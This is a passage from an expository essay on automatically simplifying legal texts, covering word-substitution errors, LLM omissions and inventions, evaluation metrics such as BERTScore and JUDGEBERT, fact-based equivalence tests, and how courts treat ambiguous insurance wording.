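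Blanking out "automobile" gives "while occupying any ___ that a relative owns". The model might suggest "car", "vehicle" and "home", all common nouns that pass the filters. Because the sentence doesn't mention the jurisdiction, it would produce the same candidates in a Montréal policy and a Florida one, although "automobile" seems to include motorcycles under Québec's *Automobile Insurance Act* and usually does not in American policies.

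**Ranking.** With the published weights, the scores might be:

| Candidate | *B* | *C* | *M* | *F* | Letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 5.7 | 3 | 12.87 |
| home | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 4 | 12.71 |
| vehicle | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 7 | 11.27 |

"Car" ranks first, and "home" is a close second because people say it so often. "Vehicle" ranks last, although it has the highest probability and is the most similar to "automobile".

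The score does not measure whether the sentence grants cover or excludes it. Replacing "automobile" with "car" could take vans and pickup trucks out of the exclusion, which would help the family, but the same change in the insurer's promise to pay would hurt them.

The chosen word can also vary from clause to clause. If the model gave "vehicle" a probability of 0.85 and "car" only 0.05 in another sentence, "vehicle" would score higher, at 12.92 to 12.72. A policy that had used one defined term throughout would then contain two undefined words, and a court might presume that they meant different things.

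### Why the wrong words look right

A masked language model learns which words fit which gaps, and words with opposite meanings often fit the same gaps. "The ___ shall repair the roof" makes sense with either "landlord" or "tenant". Broader terms fit too, since most sentences about an automobile would also make sense about a vehicle. The similarity score *C* does little to prevent these substitutions, because it also depends on the contexts in which words appear.

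In an example from Cemri and colleagues, a rule requires a plaintiff to have lived in the state for at least a year before filing for divorce. LS-BERT, an older, general-purpose program, replaced "plaintiff" with "defendant", which puts the residence requirement on the wrong person. USLT chose "spouse", which could mean either party. It also split the sentence in two and dropped "before", so the output no longer makes clear that the year of residence must come before the filing.

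In another example, USLT replaced "plaintiff" with "defendant". The original sentence oddly described prosecuting a plaintiff, so the change happened to make better sense, but the program could not tell whether the original wording was a drafting mistake or deliberate.

Word frequency is also a poor guide to legal importance. "Witnesseth" and "domicile" are both rare, but "witnesseth" usually has no legal effect, while "domicile" can decide who inherits a person's savings. Several expressions that Michigan courts had treated as significant, such as "offer", "deliver" and "occupy", are everyday words.

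USLT's comparison with court cases was meant to catch ordinary words that lawyers use in a special way. But with the made-up gap of 1.6, a word would have to be about 40 times as common in the court cases as in the subtitles, and many words with technical senses would not be. A word that USLT does not flag stays in the text and keeps its legal effect, though a lay reader may still misunderstand it.

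A greater danger is that a common word with a technical sense can pass the filters and become a replacement. "Residence" is a likely substitute for "domicile" because it is more familiar and appears in similar sentences, but the student from Ohio has a residence in Michigan and no domicile there.

### What early simplifiers did to contracts and statutes

Garimella, Sancheti and colleagues (2022), in *Text Simplification for Legal Domain*, ran several general-purpose simplifiers on sentences from contracts that companies filed with the SEC. One was BERT-LS, a word-replacing program much like USLT. They set BERT-LS to treat words that were rare in Wikipedia as difficult.

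One lease clause required the landlord to make certain repairs to the building, but required the tenant to make them if the tenant had caused the problem. BERT-LS replaced both "Landlord" and "Tenant" with "owner", so the clause no longer showed who had to repair what. It also changed "demised premises" to "deceased premises" and "gross negligence" to "gross indifference". In another contract, a stockholder approved everything that her proxy, a person authorised to vote on her behalf, "may lawfully do", and BERT-LS changed "lawfully" to "illegally".

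Two legal experts rated the output for 150 sentences, giving BERT-LS average scores of 4.94 and 4.66 out of 5 for preserving the content. These scores are high partly because the experts were asked how much of the original information remained. A sentence with one wrong word still has nearly all of its details, even if that word reverses its legal effect. The averages also include many sentences that BERT-LS may have changed little.

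Keep It Simple, a program that writes new sentences instead of swapping words, failed more obviously. Its version of the lease clause added that the tenant would receive a notice by e-mail. The experts gave it 1.30 and 1.31 for content.

Garimella and colleagues concluded that word-replacing programs would benefit from a legal lexicon. A lexicon would probably stop a program from changing "demised premises" to "deceased premises", because "demised" has a settled meaning in leases. It would help less with the family's policy, where the definitions page sets the meaning of "automobile".

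In *How to Simplify Law Automatically?*, Urchs, Muralidharan and Matthes tested two programs on an English translation of South Korean legislation. LSBert replaces words, while a combination of two systems, ACCESS and MUSS, paraphrases whole sentences. Both programs reduced the average number of words and long words, and by some measures their output was simpler than the government's plain-language version. The two examples the researchers examined closely show that these measures reveal little about legal meaning.

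One provision of the Civil Act requires a minor to have both parents' consent to marry, or a guardian's consent if neither parent is able to give it. LSBert replaced "minor" with "child" and "marry" with "meet", so the rule seems to require both parents' permission for a meeting. It also changed "guardian of minor" to "father of major". The original uses "shall" for all three duties, but LSBert replaced it with "will", then "must", then "will", and a court could treat that variation as deliberate. The paraphrasing program handled this provision well.

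It did worse on a provision that requires tenants to pay rent without delay when the harvest season ends, if the leased property has one. The paraphrase kept "such season" but left out the harvest, so the rule seems to apply to any leased object and the season is unspecified. LSBert kept the condition as a "crop year", but it changed "movable" to "fixed" and "without delay" to "without cause".

The government's plain version of the rent rule left out even more. It said only that rent is due at the end of each month unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and didn't mention harvests or the yearly payments for some kinds of land. This does less harm because the government's version explains the law without replacing it, but a farmer who relied on it could still pay at the wrong time.

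### Rewriting from a prompt

A large language model can rewrite a whole passage from an instruction, called a prompt, without separate steps for finding and ranking words. The prompt can also include the rest of the policy, the jurisdiction, the purpose of the clause and a list of words to leave unchanged. In principle, this supplies everything missing from the "automobile" example.

Some recent models are good at following a definition when the prompt gives one. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested models on 1,244 questions whose prompts gave a word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed the new meaning on 95.0 per cent of them and GPT-6 Astra on 99.8 per cent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0 per cent.

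Contracts are harder, partly because a definition may be many pages away from the clause that depends on it. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether this duty covered a similar name that was not on the list. The model answered wrongly when given only the reporting clause, and correctly when also given the definition.

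GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 contract questions of this kind, chosen to include many difficult ones. Without the definition, it got 320 wrong. Adding the definition fixed 163 of these but made 83 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

Some of the questions or stored answers were probably faulty too, because language models wrote most of them. Two models later checked 20 of the contract questions against their sources, and both supported the stored answer on only 13. The accuracy figures are therefore approximate.

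Familiar words with new meanings caused the most errors. When GPT-6 Astra answered questions about invented businesses without definitions, it got 36.5 per cent wrong when a common word had a special meaning, 12.7 per cent when the word was made up, and 4.2 per cent when the word had its usual meaning. This is why a redefined "automobile" can be riskier than an obscure Latin phrase. How common a term was barely predicted errors on the contract questions, which is further evidence against USLT's way of finding difficult words.

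Asking a model to supply the missing definition is a poor solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered about 70 per cent of the invented-business questions correctly without a definition, 71 per cent with one it had written from general knowledge, and 97 per cent with the real one.

A model may not apply a definition in its prompt to everything that follows. In experiments described in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a single later sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse the effect of a redefinition. Those experiments did not use contracts, but the same could happen with an insurance policy, which has many sentences between its definitions and its exclusions.

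Developers can also train a model to keep to a list of terms. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, explains how. The developers had a language model replace the names in existing translations with equally valid alternatives, then trained the translation model to prefer whichever version matched a glossary in the prompt. A model could do well on these examples by copying every glossary entry into its output, so for half the documents they added entries that did not belong in the text.

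The same problem could arise with a list of protected legal terms. A model that applied the list too broadly might insert "Automobile" into a clause that never used the word. Tests of such lists should therefore include some terms that the passage does not contain.

### Wrong words, omissions and inventions

Language models make some of the same mistakes as the older programs, but because they rewrite whole passages, they can also drop or add a condition. Le (2026) counted these errors separately in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, a study of 60 difficult articles from Vietnam's Penal Code, Civil Code and Land Law. Four models each explained every article twice in simple terms, with a practical example, producing 480 responses. At least two of five law students independently marked the errors in each response, and the group then settled any disagreements.

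The table combines some of Le's nine categories.

| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted a core element or an exception | 53 | 47 | 44 | 21 | 165 |
| Invented a fact or legal consequence | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 | 71 |
| Misexplained a legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
| Oversimplified the rule | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 73 |
| Contradicted itself | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
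| Gave an incorrect or irrelevant example | 33 | 52 | 42 | 40 | 167 |
| Total | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 | 594 |

Omissions were more than twice as common as inventions. Grok-1 never left out a core element of a rule, but it left out exceptions 21 times, about as often as the other models did. An exception can matter as much as the rule, as in the third layer of the Wyble family's policy.

Misexplaining a term is the closest error to a bad word swap. Claude 3 Opus misexplained the most terms and made the most errors overall, yet it received the highest average score for legal accuracy, 4.71 out of 5. Le attributes this to how well it handled the simpler parts of each article, which hid its mistakes on the difficult parts.

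These models are now several generations old, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current ones make mistakes. The two responses to each article came from the same prompt with little randomness, so some errors probably appear twice. The number of bad examples is also high partly because the task required the models to supply examples, which a tool that only rewrites a clause would not have to do. The categories are still useful because each kind of error calls for a different check. A reviewer can find a wrong word by comparing terms, but to find an omission she has to check that each condition in the original appears in the new version.

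Models can lose more of the original as they make a text easier. In *Evaluating the Simplification of Brazilian Legal Rulings in LLMs*, de Paula and Camilo (2024) had the models Llama-3 and Sabiá-2 rewrite 10,000 texts from court rulings in São Paulo at five levels of difficulty, ranging from the last years of secondary school down to 11-year-olds.

Llama-3 cut complex vocabulary by 51 per cent at the hardest level and 71 per cent at the easiest, but the similarity of its output to the original fell from 78.1 to 72.0 on a 100-point scale. Sabiá-2 showed the same pattern. Vocabulary differed little between the two easiest levels, which suggests that the models had nearly reached their limit for simplifying it.

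Lower similarity does not prove that the legal meaning changed, because any thorough rewrite uses different words. But some legal meaning was lost in one example, where a ruling said that the claim's success was warranted. The simplified version at the hardest level said that the case should be decided in the plaintiff's favour. The version for 12-year-olds said only that the case "goes well for the plaintiff", which no longer says who should win.

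The prompts also had to tell the models not to add facts. In some cases, a model had stated something that a reader might infer from the ruling but that the judge had not written. The inference may be reasonable, but in a ruling it can look like the judge's finding.

Shortening a text has a similar drawback. In *LegalSim-PT*, Scalercio, Finatto and Paes (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify about 2.2 million Brazilian legal documents. They kept a pair of original and simplified texts only if the two were similar enough and the simplified one was easier to read and had a smaller vocabulary. Only 44 per cent of the pairs passed, although some of the rest may have failed because the new text was no simpler, not because it was wrong.

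In the pairs that passed, the average length fell from 628 words to 204. Three volunteers, two trained in linguistics and one in law, rated 40 of the simplified documents. They scored meaning at 4.7 out of 5 for a group with high similarity and good readability gains, and 4.3 for a group near the cut-off. But across all the simplifications they rated, including those by two other models, shorter versions tended to preserve less of the content (the correlation between relative length and meaning score was 0.43).

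Simple language can also hide that a word has several meanings. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English words such as "bat". They counted an answer as complete if it gave all the main meanings, or made clear that there were others or that the meaning depended on context. Depending on the model, 69 to 84 per cent of answers to an ordinary request were complete. This fell to 22 to 44 per cent when they asked for simple language, and to at most 16 per cent when they asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old.

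The words had no surrounding text, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a clause that makes the meaning clear. They better fit a reader who sees "discharge" in a letter and asks a chatbot to explain the word simply. The chatbot may tell her about leaving hospital when the letter is about her debts. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that some words have more than one meaning considerably raised the share of complete answers, by 39 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick when the request asked for simple language.

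Training on legal examples may also help. *Decode the Law* introduces a set of more than 6,000 legal passages paired with simplified versions. Models given extra training on these pairs produced better and more factually consistent simplifications than models given only instructions and examples in the prompt. This training can teach a model how lawyers usually simplify a term, but the model will still need the definitions page to know what "automobile" means in a particular policy.

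## Measuring whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning

Having lawyers check thousands of rewritten clauses is too expensive, so developers mostly rely on metrics, programs that score a simplified text by comparing it with the original. The common metrics measure how similar the two texts are, so a one-word change can score well even if it alters the text's legal effect.

### What similarity scores measure

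Suppose a home insurance policy contains this promise: "We will pay for damage to your fence caused by any automobile." An editor considers two rewrites:

- **A:** "We will pay for damage to your fence caused by any vehicle."
- **B:** "We will pay if any automobile damages your fence."

Rewrite A extends the cover to bicycles. Rewrite B is shorter, and under it the insurer would pay the same claims as under the original after nearly any accident, so a useful metric would score it higher than Rewrite A.

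The simplest metrics count shared words. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Rewrite A shares 11 of 13 words with the original and scores 0.85, while B shares 7 of 14 and scores 0.50. BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, counts matching words and phrases and would also score A higher.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to fix a different fault of word counting, which is that it penalises synonyms. As a match for "people like foreign cars", BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It measures how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for words that people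 use in similar ways. It then matches every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the results:

*R* = average best match for the words of the original

*P* = average best match for the words of the rewrite

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If "automobile" and "vehicle" have a similarity of 0.9 and the other words of rewrite A match perfectly, *R* and *P* are both (11 + 0.9) / 12, and *F* is 0.99. For rewrite B, if "damages" matches "damage" at 0.9 and the words without a counterpart ("for", "to", "caused", "by" and "if") have best matches of only 0.6, *R* is 0.86, *P* is 0.94 and *F* is 0.90. These similarities are made up, and real vectors for the unchanged words would shift a little with their context, but the example shows that BERTScore treats a near-synonym as almost the same word, as its designers intended, and then averages the small remaining difference over all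 the words. In a 60-word clause, the same swap would lower *F* by less than 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues reported that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors. In their example, one of 560 machine translations named a lack of English, instead of German, as a major obstacle to finding work. Human judges ranked it 558th best, but BERTScore ranked it 131st.

They also found that BERTScore coped better than older metrics with pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. But *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) tested whether several BERT-based metrics score a true paraphrase that shares few words with the original above a sentence that shares many words but has a different meaning. The metrics were not robust to this test because they still relied on word overlap.

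### A dataset of legal judgments

Beauchemin and colleagues set out to build a metric specifically for legal meaning. By their definition, a simplified text keeps the legal meaning to the extent that it conveys the original's legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. A text can therefore keep legal meaning to a greater or lesser degree, whereas two wordings are either legally equivalent or not.

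The researchers collected 312 difficult passages, each one to five sentences long, from two standard Québec insurance forms, one for cars and one for homes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a short instruction to simplify each passage while keeping its meaning. Simplifying all of them cost less than $5. The researchers used 15 pairs of original and simplified passages for practice and published the other 297, with human ratings, as a dataset called FrJUDGE.

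The raters were five native French speakers in at least their second year of law school. They spent up to five minutes on each pair. A student first decided what kind of provision the passage was, such as a definition or an exclusion, and then placed the simplification in one of three bands: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or "off-track" (1). Starting from the top of the band, the student took off one point for each error of these types:

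- **Hallucination:** the simplification adds a fact, such as cover for a risk that the original does not mention.
- **Omission:** it leaves out something essential, such as the maximum payment.
- **Inconsistency:** it replaces a legal term in some places but not in others.
- **Confusion:** it contradicts the original, for instance on when the policyholder must report a claim.

An accurate simplification with two omissions would therefore score 8.

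Two students chosen at random gave the same passage the same score only 26 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that would result from chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8. The students reached 0.55 on the kind of provision but only 0.10 on legal meaning, where they disagreed about 90 per cent as much as they would have by scoring at random.

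The figure of 0.10 somewhat understates the agreement. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, reanalysed the scores and found that it comes from a version of alpha that treats 9 and 10 as just as far apart as 1 and 10. A version that takes the order of the scores into account gives 0.33, which is still low.

The students disagreed mostly because three were lenient, with an average score of 7.6, and two were strict, with an average of 4.3. On 63 per cent of the passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Beauchemin and colleagues averaged the five scores, so a passage that three students rated 10 and two rated 1 would get 6.4, which is not close to any student's score.

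They do not regard the split as a problem, because interpreting a legal text is partly a matter of judgment. That describes legal work reasonably well, but it also makes the average a poor standard of truth. A developer might learn more from knowing which passages divided the students.

### How well metrics match the students

The researchers used FrJUDGE to train JUDGEBERT, a French language model with 112 million parameters, to predict the average score. They trained it on about 60 per cent of the passages, tested it on about 90 others, and repeated this ten times with different random splits. The table compares it with some existing metrics. A correlation of 1 means a metric's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the students', and 0 means no linear relationship.

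| Metric | How it works | Correlation, real passages | Correlation, padded test set | Scores above the students' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUDGEBERT | Trained on the students' scores | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0% |
| BERTScore | Matches word vectors | 0.46 | 0.94 | 82% |
| MeaningBERT | Trained on ratings of everyday simplifications | 0.17 | 0.81 | 82% |
| SBERT | Compares one vector per sentence | 0.13 | 0.92 | 77% |
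| QuestEval | Checks whether the new text answers questions about the old one | −0.05 | 0.68 | 28% |

JUDGEBERT's 0.74 is much better than the existing metrics' scores. Most of those metrics were at a disadvantage because they use English language models and the passages are in French. But Baral tested two French versions of BERTScore, which scored 0.29 and 0.48, so the language does not explain much of the gap.

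BERTScore rated a passage higher than the students did 82 per cent of the time. Overrating is the worse error for anyone deciding whether to publish a simplified clause, because a metric that is too strict only wastes a reviewer's time. However, the figure mainly reflects scale, since similarity scores for related texts tend to bunch near the top and multiplying them by ten gives nearly every passage a high mark. When Baral adjusted the French versions to the students' scale, they rated passages too high only about half the time, as expected of any metric that errs equally in both directions.

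The 0 per cent for JUDGEBERT is therefore odd. A model trained to predict a score normally overestimates it about as often as it underestimates it, and Beauchemin and colleagues do not explain how theirs could have underestimated the score for every passage in ten test sets.

### Why 0.97 is misleading

The researchers also ran two sanity checks. They argued that a good metric should give the highest score to a sentence paired with itself and the lowest score to two unrelated sentences, such as one from the *Automobile Insurance Act* and one from the *Highway Safety Code*. JUDGEBERT failed both checks every time. They then added 297 identical pairs and 297 unrelated pairs to the data and trained a second version, which passed both checks every time and reached a correlation of 0.97.

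Two-thirds of the pairs in the padded data are extremely easy to score. Any metric that scores identical texts high and unrelated texts low will correlate well with the labels, even if it is useless on real simplifications. SBERT's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.92 on the padded test set, although the metric itself did not change. The relevant figure for simplified clauses is 0.74.

Even the 0.74 should be interpreted cautiously, since Baral found that the difference in length between the original and the simplification correlates with the students' scores at 0.64, better than any of the similarity metrics. This is probably because omission was the most common error, and omissions shorten a text. JUDGEBERT may have learned more than differences in length, but the researchers did not compare it with a length count.

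They do acknowledge other weaknesses. The training set is very small for a model of this size, and JUDGEBERT's error stayed much higher on unseen passages than on the training passages, a sign that it had partly memorised the training passages. The researchers trained and tested the model only on text from Québec insurance forms. They estimated that a comparison between the padded version and BERTScore had a statistical power of 0.33, meaning roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a real difference.

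A more serious limitation for studying synonyms is that neither GPT-4 Turbo nor the students saw the rest of the policy. One original passage said that a paragraph of an exclusion did not apply "under the following conditions". The simplified version replaced this phrase with "under certain conditions", so the reader no longer knows where to find them. A student who saw only that sentence could not look up the conditions or read the paragraph it referred to. The researchers explain that annotating whole contracts would have cost far more than their $5,000 budget.

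The missing context also matters for "automobile" and "vehicle", the researchers' own example of a difference in legal meaning. Their guidelines do not treat a uniform change from one to the other as an inconsistency, which makes sense within a passage of a few sentences. But if the rest of the policy keeps "automobile", "vehicle" becomes a stray synonym, like "machinery" in the dairy's contract. And if the policy defines "automobile", the passage no longer uses the defined term.

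A student could still have marked the change as a confusion, but the four error types don't explicitly include replacing a word with a broader one. A student who noticed the change would normally have taken off one point, leaving a score of 9 and the label "accurate".

### Tests that change one word

A direct way to test whether a metric measures legal meaning is to change a text's meaning while changing little else. Baral took sentences from the same two Québec statutes and made one small edit to each, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), swapping the insurer and the insured, removing a negative or multiplying an amount by ten. The resulting dataset, LexFlip, has 373 pairs of original and edited sentences, with an average word overlap of 93 per cent on the Jaccard index.

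Baral then calculated how much of a metric's working range the edit uses up:

margin = (score for identical pair − score for edited pair) / (score for identical pair − score for unrelated pair)

The margin is 0 when an edited sentence scores the same as an identical one and 1 when it scores as low as an unrelated one. One French version of BERTScore gave 1.000 to identical pairs, 0.982 to edited pairs and 0.193 to unrelated ones, so its margin is 0.018 / 0.807, or about 0.02.

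| Measure | Margin on LexFlip | Correlation with the law students |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way inference model | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek model using the students' scale | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Jaccard index | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore, better French version | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore, other French version | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Difference in length | 0.01 | 0.64 |

BERTScore passes the check on identical pairs perfectly, but its score hardly changes when a duty becomes a discretion. The length count matches the students' judgments better than BERTScore does, but it changes even less when a duty becomes a discretion.

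Unlike the others, the inference model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and Baral ran it in both directions. A rewrite that does not follow from the original has probably added something, and one that does not imply the original has probably lost something. This suits broader terms particularly well, since "an automobile hit the fence" implies "a vehicle hit the fence" but not the reverse. The model was the most sensitive measure in the table, but it would have failed Beauchemin and colleagues' check on identical pairs because it gave sentences paired with themselves an average score of only 0.78.

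DeepSeek's model matched the students best. But on their scale, it gave an average of 6.7 out of 10 to sentences whose legal effect Baral had changed, partly because a reversal counts as only one error. When Baral removed the list of error types from the prompt, the margin rose from about 0.42 to 0.69. The model also gave 4.7 to sentences in which "must" had become "may" but 8.0 to those in which "may" had become "must", although both edits change the legal effect.

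Baral decided that each edit in LexFlip changed the legal meaning and did not ask lawyers to confirm it. That is safe for "must" and "may" but would be less so for subtler pairs. Inference models train on many examples of negation and opposites, so the 0.67 may partly reflect that training. LexFlip also had no control group of harmless one-word changes, so a measure that reacted to every change would do well on it. Such a measure would be useless to an editor, who needs to distinguish harmless swaps, such as "begin" for "commence", from swaps that change the legal meaning, such as "vehicle" for "automobile".

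Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested models on whole contracts. They used a language model to plant flaws in American commercial contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. One type of flaw was "misaligned terminology", which includes using a defined term inconsistently. In the simplest test, a model was given the original and the altered contract and asked whether there was any discrepancy. On contracts with inconsistent terms from one of the two source collections, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 50 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48 per cent, Llama 3.3 40 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 32 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 91 per cent of the flawed contracts, but only because it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

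These models are small or old, and current ones are far stronger. But newer models would not fix a flaw in the test itself. Real contracts often contain inconsistencies that nobody planted, so a model that answered "yes" to an unaltered contract may sometimes have been right. Language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the planted flaws, and a legal expert confirmed only that the categories were realistic.

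Formal logic can find outright contradictions more reliably. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes ContractCheck, a program that found every inconsistency its developers had planted in a contract for the sale of a company, such as one clause giving the seller 100 per cent of the shares and another giving 90 per cent. But a changed word can alter a text's legal meaning without creating a contradiction. "The Owner shall repair the machinery" is consistent with the rest of the dairy's contract, and a policy that says "vehicle" throughout is also consistent.

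### Asking readers and asking experts

Researchers can test whether a simplified text keeps its meaning by asking its readers comprehension questions about the original. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) used 60 passages from newspaper articles, each with three multiple-choice questions about the original. They gave 112 native English speakers either the original, a version simplified by a person, or the output of one of nine simplification programs. Readers could also answer that the passage did not support any of the choices.

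Readers of the originals got 78 per cent of the questions right, and readers of the human simplifications 77 per cent. The best program reached 76 per cent and ChatGPT 74 per cent, while Keep It Simple, which had added a made-up e-mail notice to a lease, managed about 20 per cent. Even for the best programs, readers marked at least 14 per cent of the questions as unanswerable, but they did the same for 12 to 14 per cent of the questions on the human-written texts, so most of these answers come from difficult questions and cautious readers. BERTScores comparing each output with the original hardly predicted readers' accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.03 across the nine programs.

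Asking readers questions about a text detects lost information well, and a lawyer could write questions about the conditions and exceptions in a clause. The method is weaker for legal synonyms because it reveals only the differences that the question writer thought to ask about. For example, readers of "any automobile" and "any vehicle" would give the same answers about a car. Readers' answers also reflect their own understanding of the text, which may differ from what a court would decide.

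Expert reviewers know terms of art, can look up cases and can read the whole document, but they are still fallible. The law students disagreed widely when they had to give their overall impression as a number, and almost nobody who reviewed the restyled Civil Rules objected to "should" in Rule 56. An overall score also doesn't show what worried the reviewer. It is better to ask experts what would happen on particular facts, because two lawyers who would score a clause 4 and 9 may well agree that a cyclist's accident falls inside one wording and outside the other.

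### Testing with borderline facts

A reviewer can test legal equivalence directly by listing facts, deciding the outcome under each wording and counting the facts on which the outcomes differ. If *O*₁(*f*) and *O*₂(*f*) are the outcomes of the two wordings on facts *f*, the count is

*D* = the number of listed facts *f* for which *O*₁(*f*) ≠ *O*₂(*f*).

The best facts to test with are those that one word clearly covers and its synonym might not. Good sources include past lawsuits and the items people disagreed about in Tobia's surveys.

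The table applies this to the fence clause and rewrite A. In each row, something collides with the fence. The original clause appears twice, once assuming that the policy defines "automobile" as Québec's *Automobile Insurance Act* does, and once assuming an American policy that leaves the word undefined. Neither policy defines "vehicle".

| What hits the fence | "Automobile", Québec definition | "Automobile", usual American reading | "Vehicle" |
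|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's car | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A driverless taxi | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A motorcycle | Pays | Does not pay | Pays |
| A pedal bicycle | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| A horse-drawn cart | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| A golf cart | Unsettled | Unsettled | Pays |
| A canoe, in a flood | Does not pay | Does not pay | Unsettled |
| A light aeroplane | Does not pay | Does not pay | Unsettled |

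With the Québec definition, the outcome changes for the bicycle and the horse-drawn cart, and might change for the golf cart, the canoe and the aeroplane, so *D* is between 2 and 5. Under the American reading, the outcome also changes for the motorcycle, so *D* is between 3 and 6. The wordings are not equivalent in either case.

The bicycle is entered as a vehicle because most people in Tobia's first experiment called it one, although a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that written sources rarely use the word that way. The same post reports that a search found no use of "vehicle" for an aeroplane. Most of Tobia's participants called an aeroplane a vehicle, but Holmes read the word more narrowly, so "unsettled" is the fair entry for the aeroplane.

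The size of *D* means little by itself, because it depends on the list. Adding ten more makes of car to the list would leave *D* at 2 but make the wordings look closer. One clear difference rules out equivalence, so the editor then needs to know how much that difference matters. If 10,000 of these policies produced ten bicycle claims of $150 and one cart claim of $900 in a year, the change would cost the insurer an extra $2,400, which it might accept for a clause that is easier to read. In a policy that covers injuries, the same change could cost far more.

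Rewrite B gives the same outcome as the original in all eight rows because it keeps "automobile". But the rows vary only what hits the fence, and B changes a different part of the sentence. Suppose a car hits a tree and the tree falls on the fence. Under the original, the damage is arguably "caused by" an automobile, but under rewrite B the insurer could say that the tree damaged the fence. Each change in wording therefore needs its own test cases, and a heavily rewritten clause may need dozens.

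The outcomes in the table are also predictions. In Martínez's study of disputed words, even lawyers with a financial incentive to be right predicted the majority's reading only about four times out of five, and courts did not always adopt that reading. A careful reviewer will get some rows wrong, and a judge who thought the insurer could not have meant to cover canoes might rely on another clause the reviewer overlooked.

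Language models could apply both wordings to hundreds of facts cheaply, but a model may answer from what contracts usually say instead of from the wording it is given. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) measured this in a study of how well models predict a contract's treatment of an issue from the rest of its text. The models were right 88 per cent of the time with the real contract and 68 per cent with only its title. When the researchers rewrote contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60 per cent. The drop suggests that the models did use the text, but the 68 per cent shows that they can often answer correctly without it. A model that predicts that home policies cover damage by cars but not by bicycles might therefore give the same answers for "automobile" and "vehicle". Including a few facts with known answers, such as damage by a bicycle, would expose this.

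Even if reviewers find no difference in legal meaning between the original and simplified texts, they may have missed one. A reviewer who compared "automobile" with "motor vehicle" in 1980 would probably not have thought of an electric scooter, which might count as a motor vehicle but not as an automobile.

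## The legal status of simplified texts, and safeguards

When a simplified text changes the legal meaning and no reviewer notices, who loses money or a right depends mainly on whether the text replaces the original or only explains it. If it replaces the original, courts apply the new wording, and the party that drafted it usually bears the loss from any unclear words. If it only explains the original, the original usually prevails, and the reader who trusted the explanation tends to bear the loss. A customer who gets a wrong explanation from a company may be entitled to compensation, but a citizen who gets one from a government often is not.

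### Texts that replace the original

In March 1995, a 16-year-old Californian named Kelly found a handgun in his mother's coat pocket. He took out the clip, thought the gun was unloaded and pulled the trigger, killing his friend Christopher Mitchell. A juvenile court found that this was involuntary manslaughter. Christopher's parents sued Kelly and Kelly's parents, whose home insurance covered liability for accidents but excluded injury arising from "any illegal act", a phrase the policy did not define.

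In *Safeco Ins. Co. v. Robert S.* (2001), the California Supreme Court interpreted an insurance policy that excluded "illegal" acts. The majority reasoned that if "illegal" meant "against any law", the exclusion would leave almost nothing covered, because negligence is against the law too. The insurer, Safeco, argued that it meant "criminal", and two thesauruses listed the words as synonyms. But insurers commonly use the phrase "criminal acts" in exclusions, and the majority would not rewrite the policy for an insurer that had chosen a different word. It rejected the whole exclusion as invalid, so Safeco had to defend the family and cover the claim.

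The court relied on the rule of *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"). In California, judges first read an ambiguous term as the insurer believed the customer understood it. If that does not resolve the ambiguity, they read the term against the party that caused the uncertainty. The rule puts the loss on the party that could most easily have prevented it, here by adding a definition.

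Justice Marvin Baxter, joined by one colleague, agreed that Kelly's parents had cover but would have denied it to Kelly. He argued that any lay reader would know that "illegal" at least includes crimes. His reading seems more natural. A broader word in an exclusion should take away more cover, but under the majority's approach it took away none. An editor who replaced "criminal" with "illegal" could therefore cause an insurer to lose the entire exclusion.

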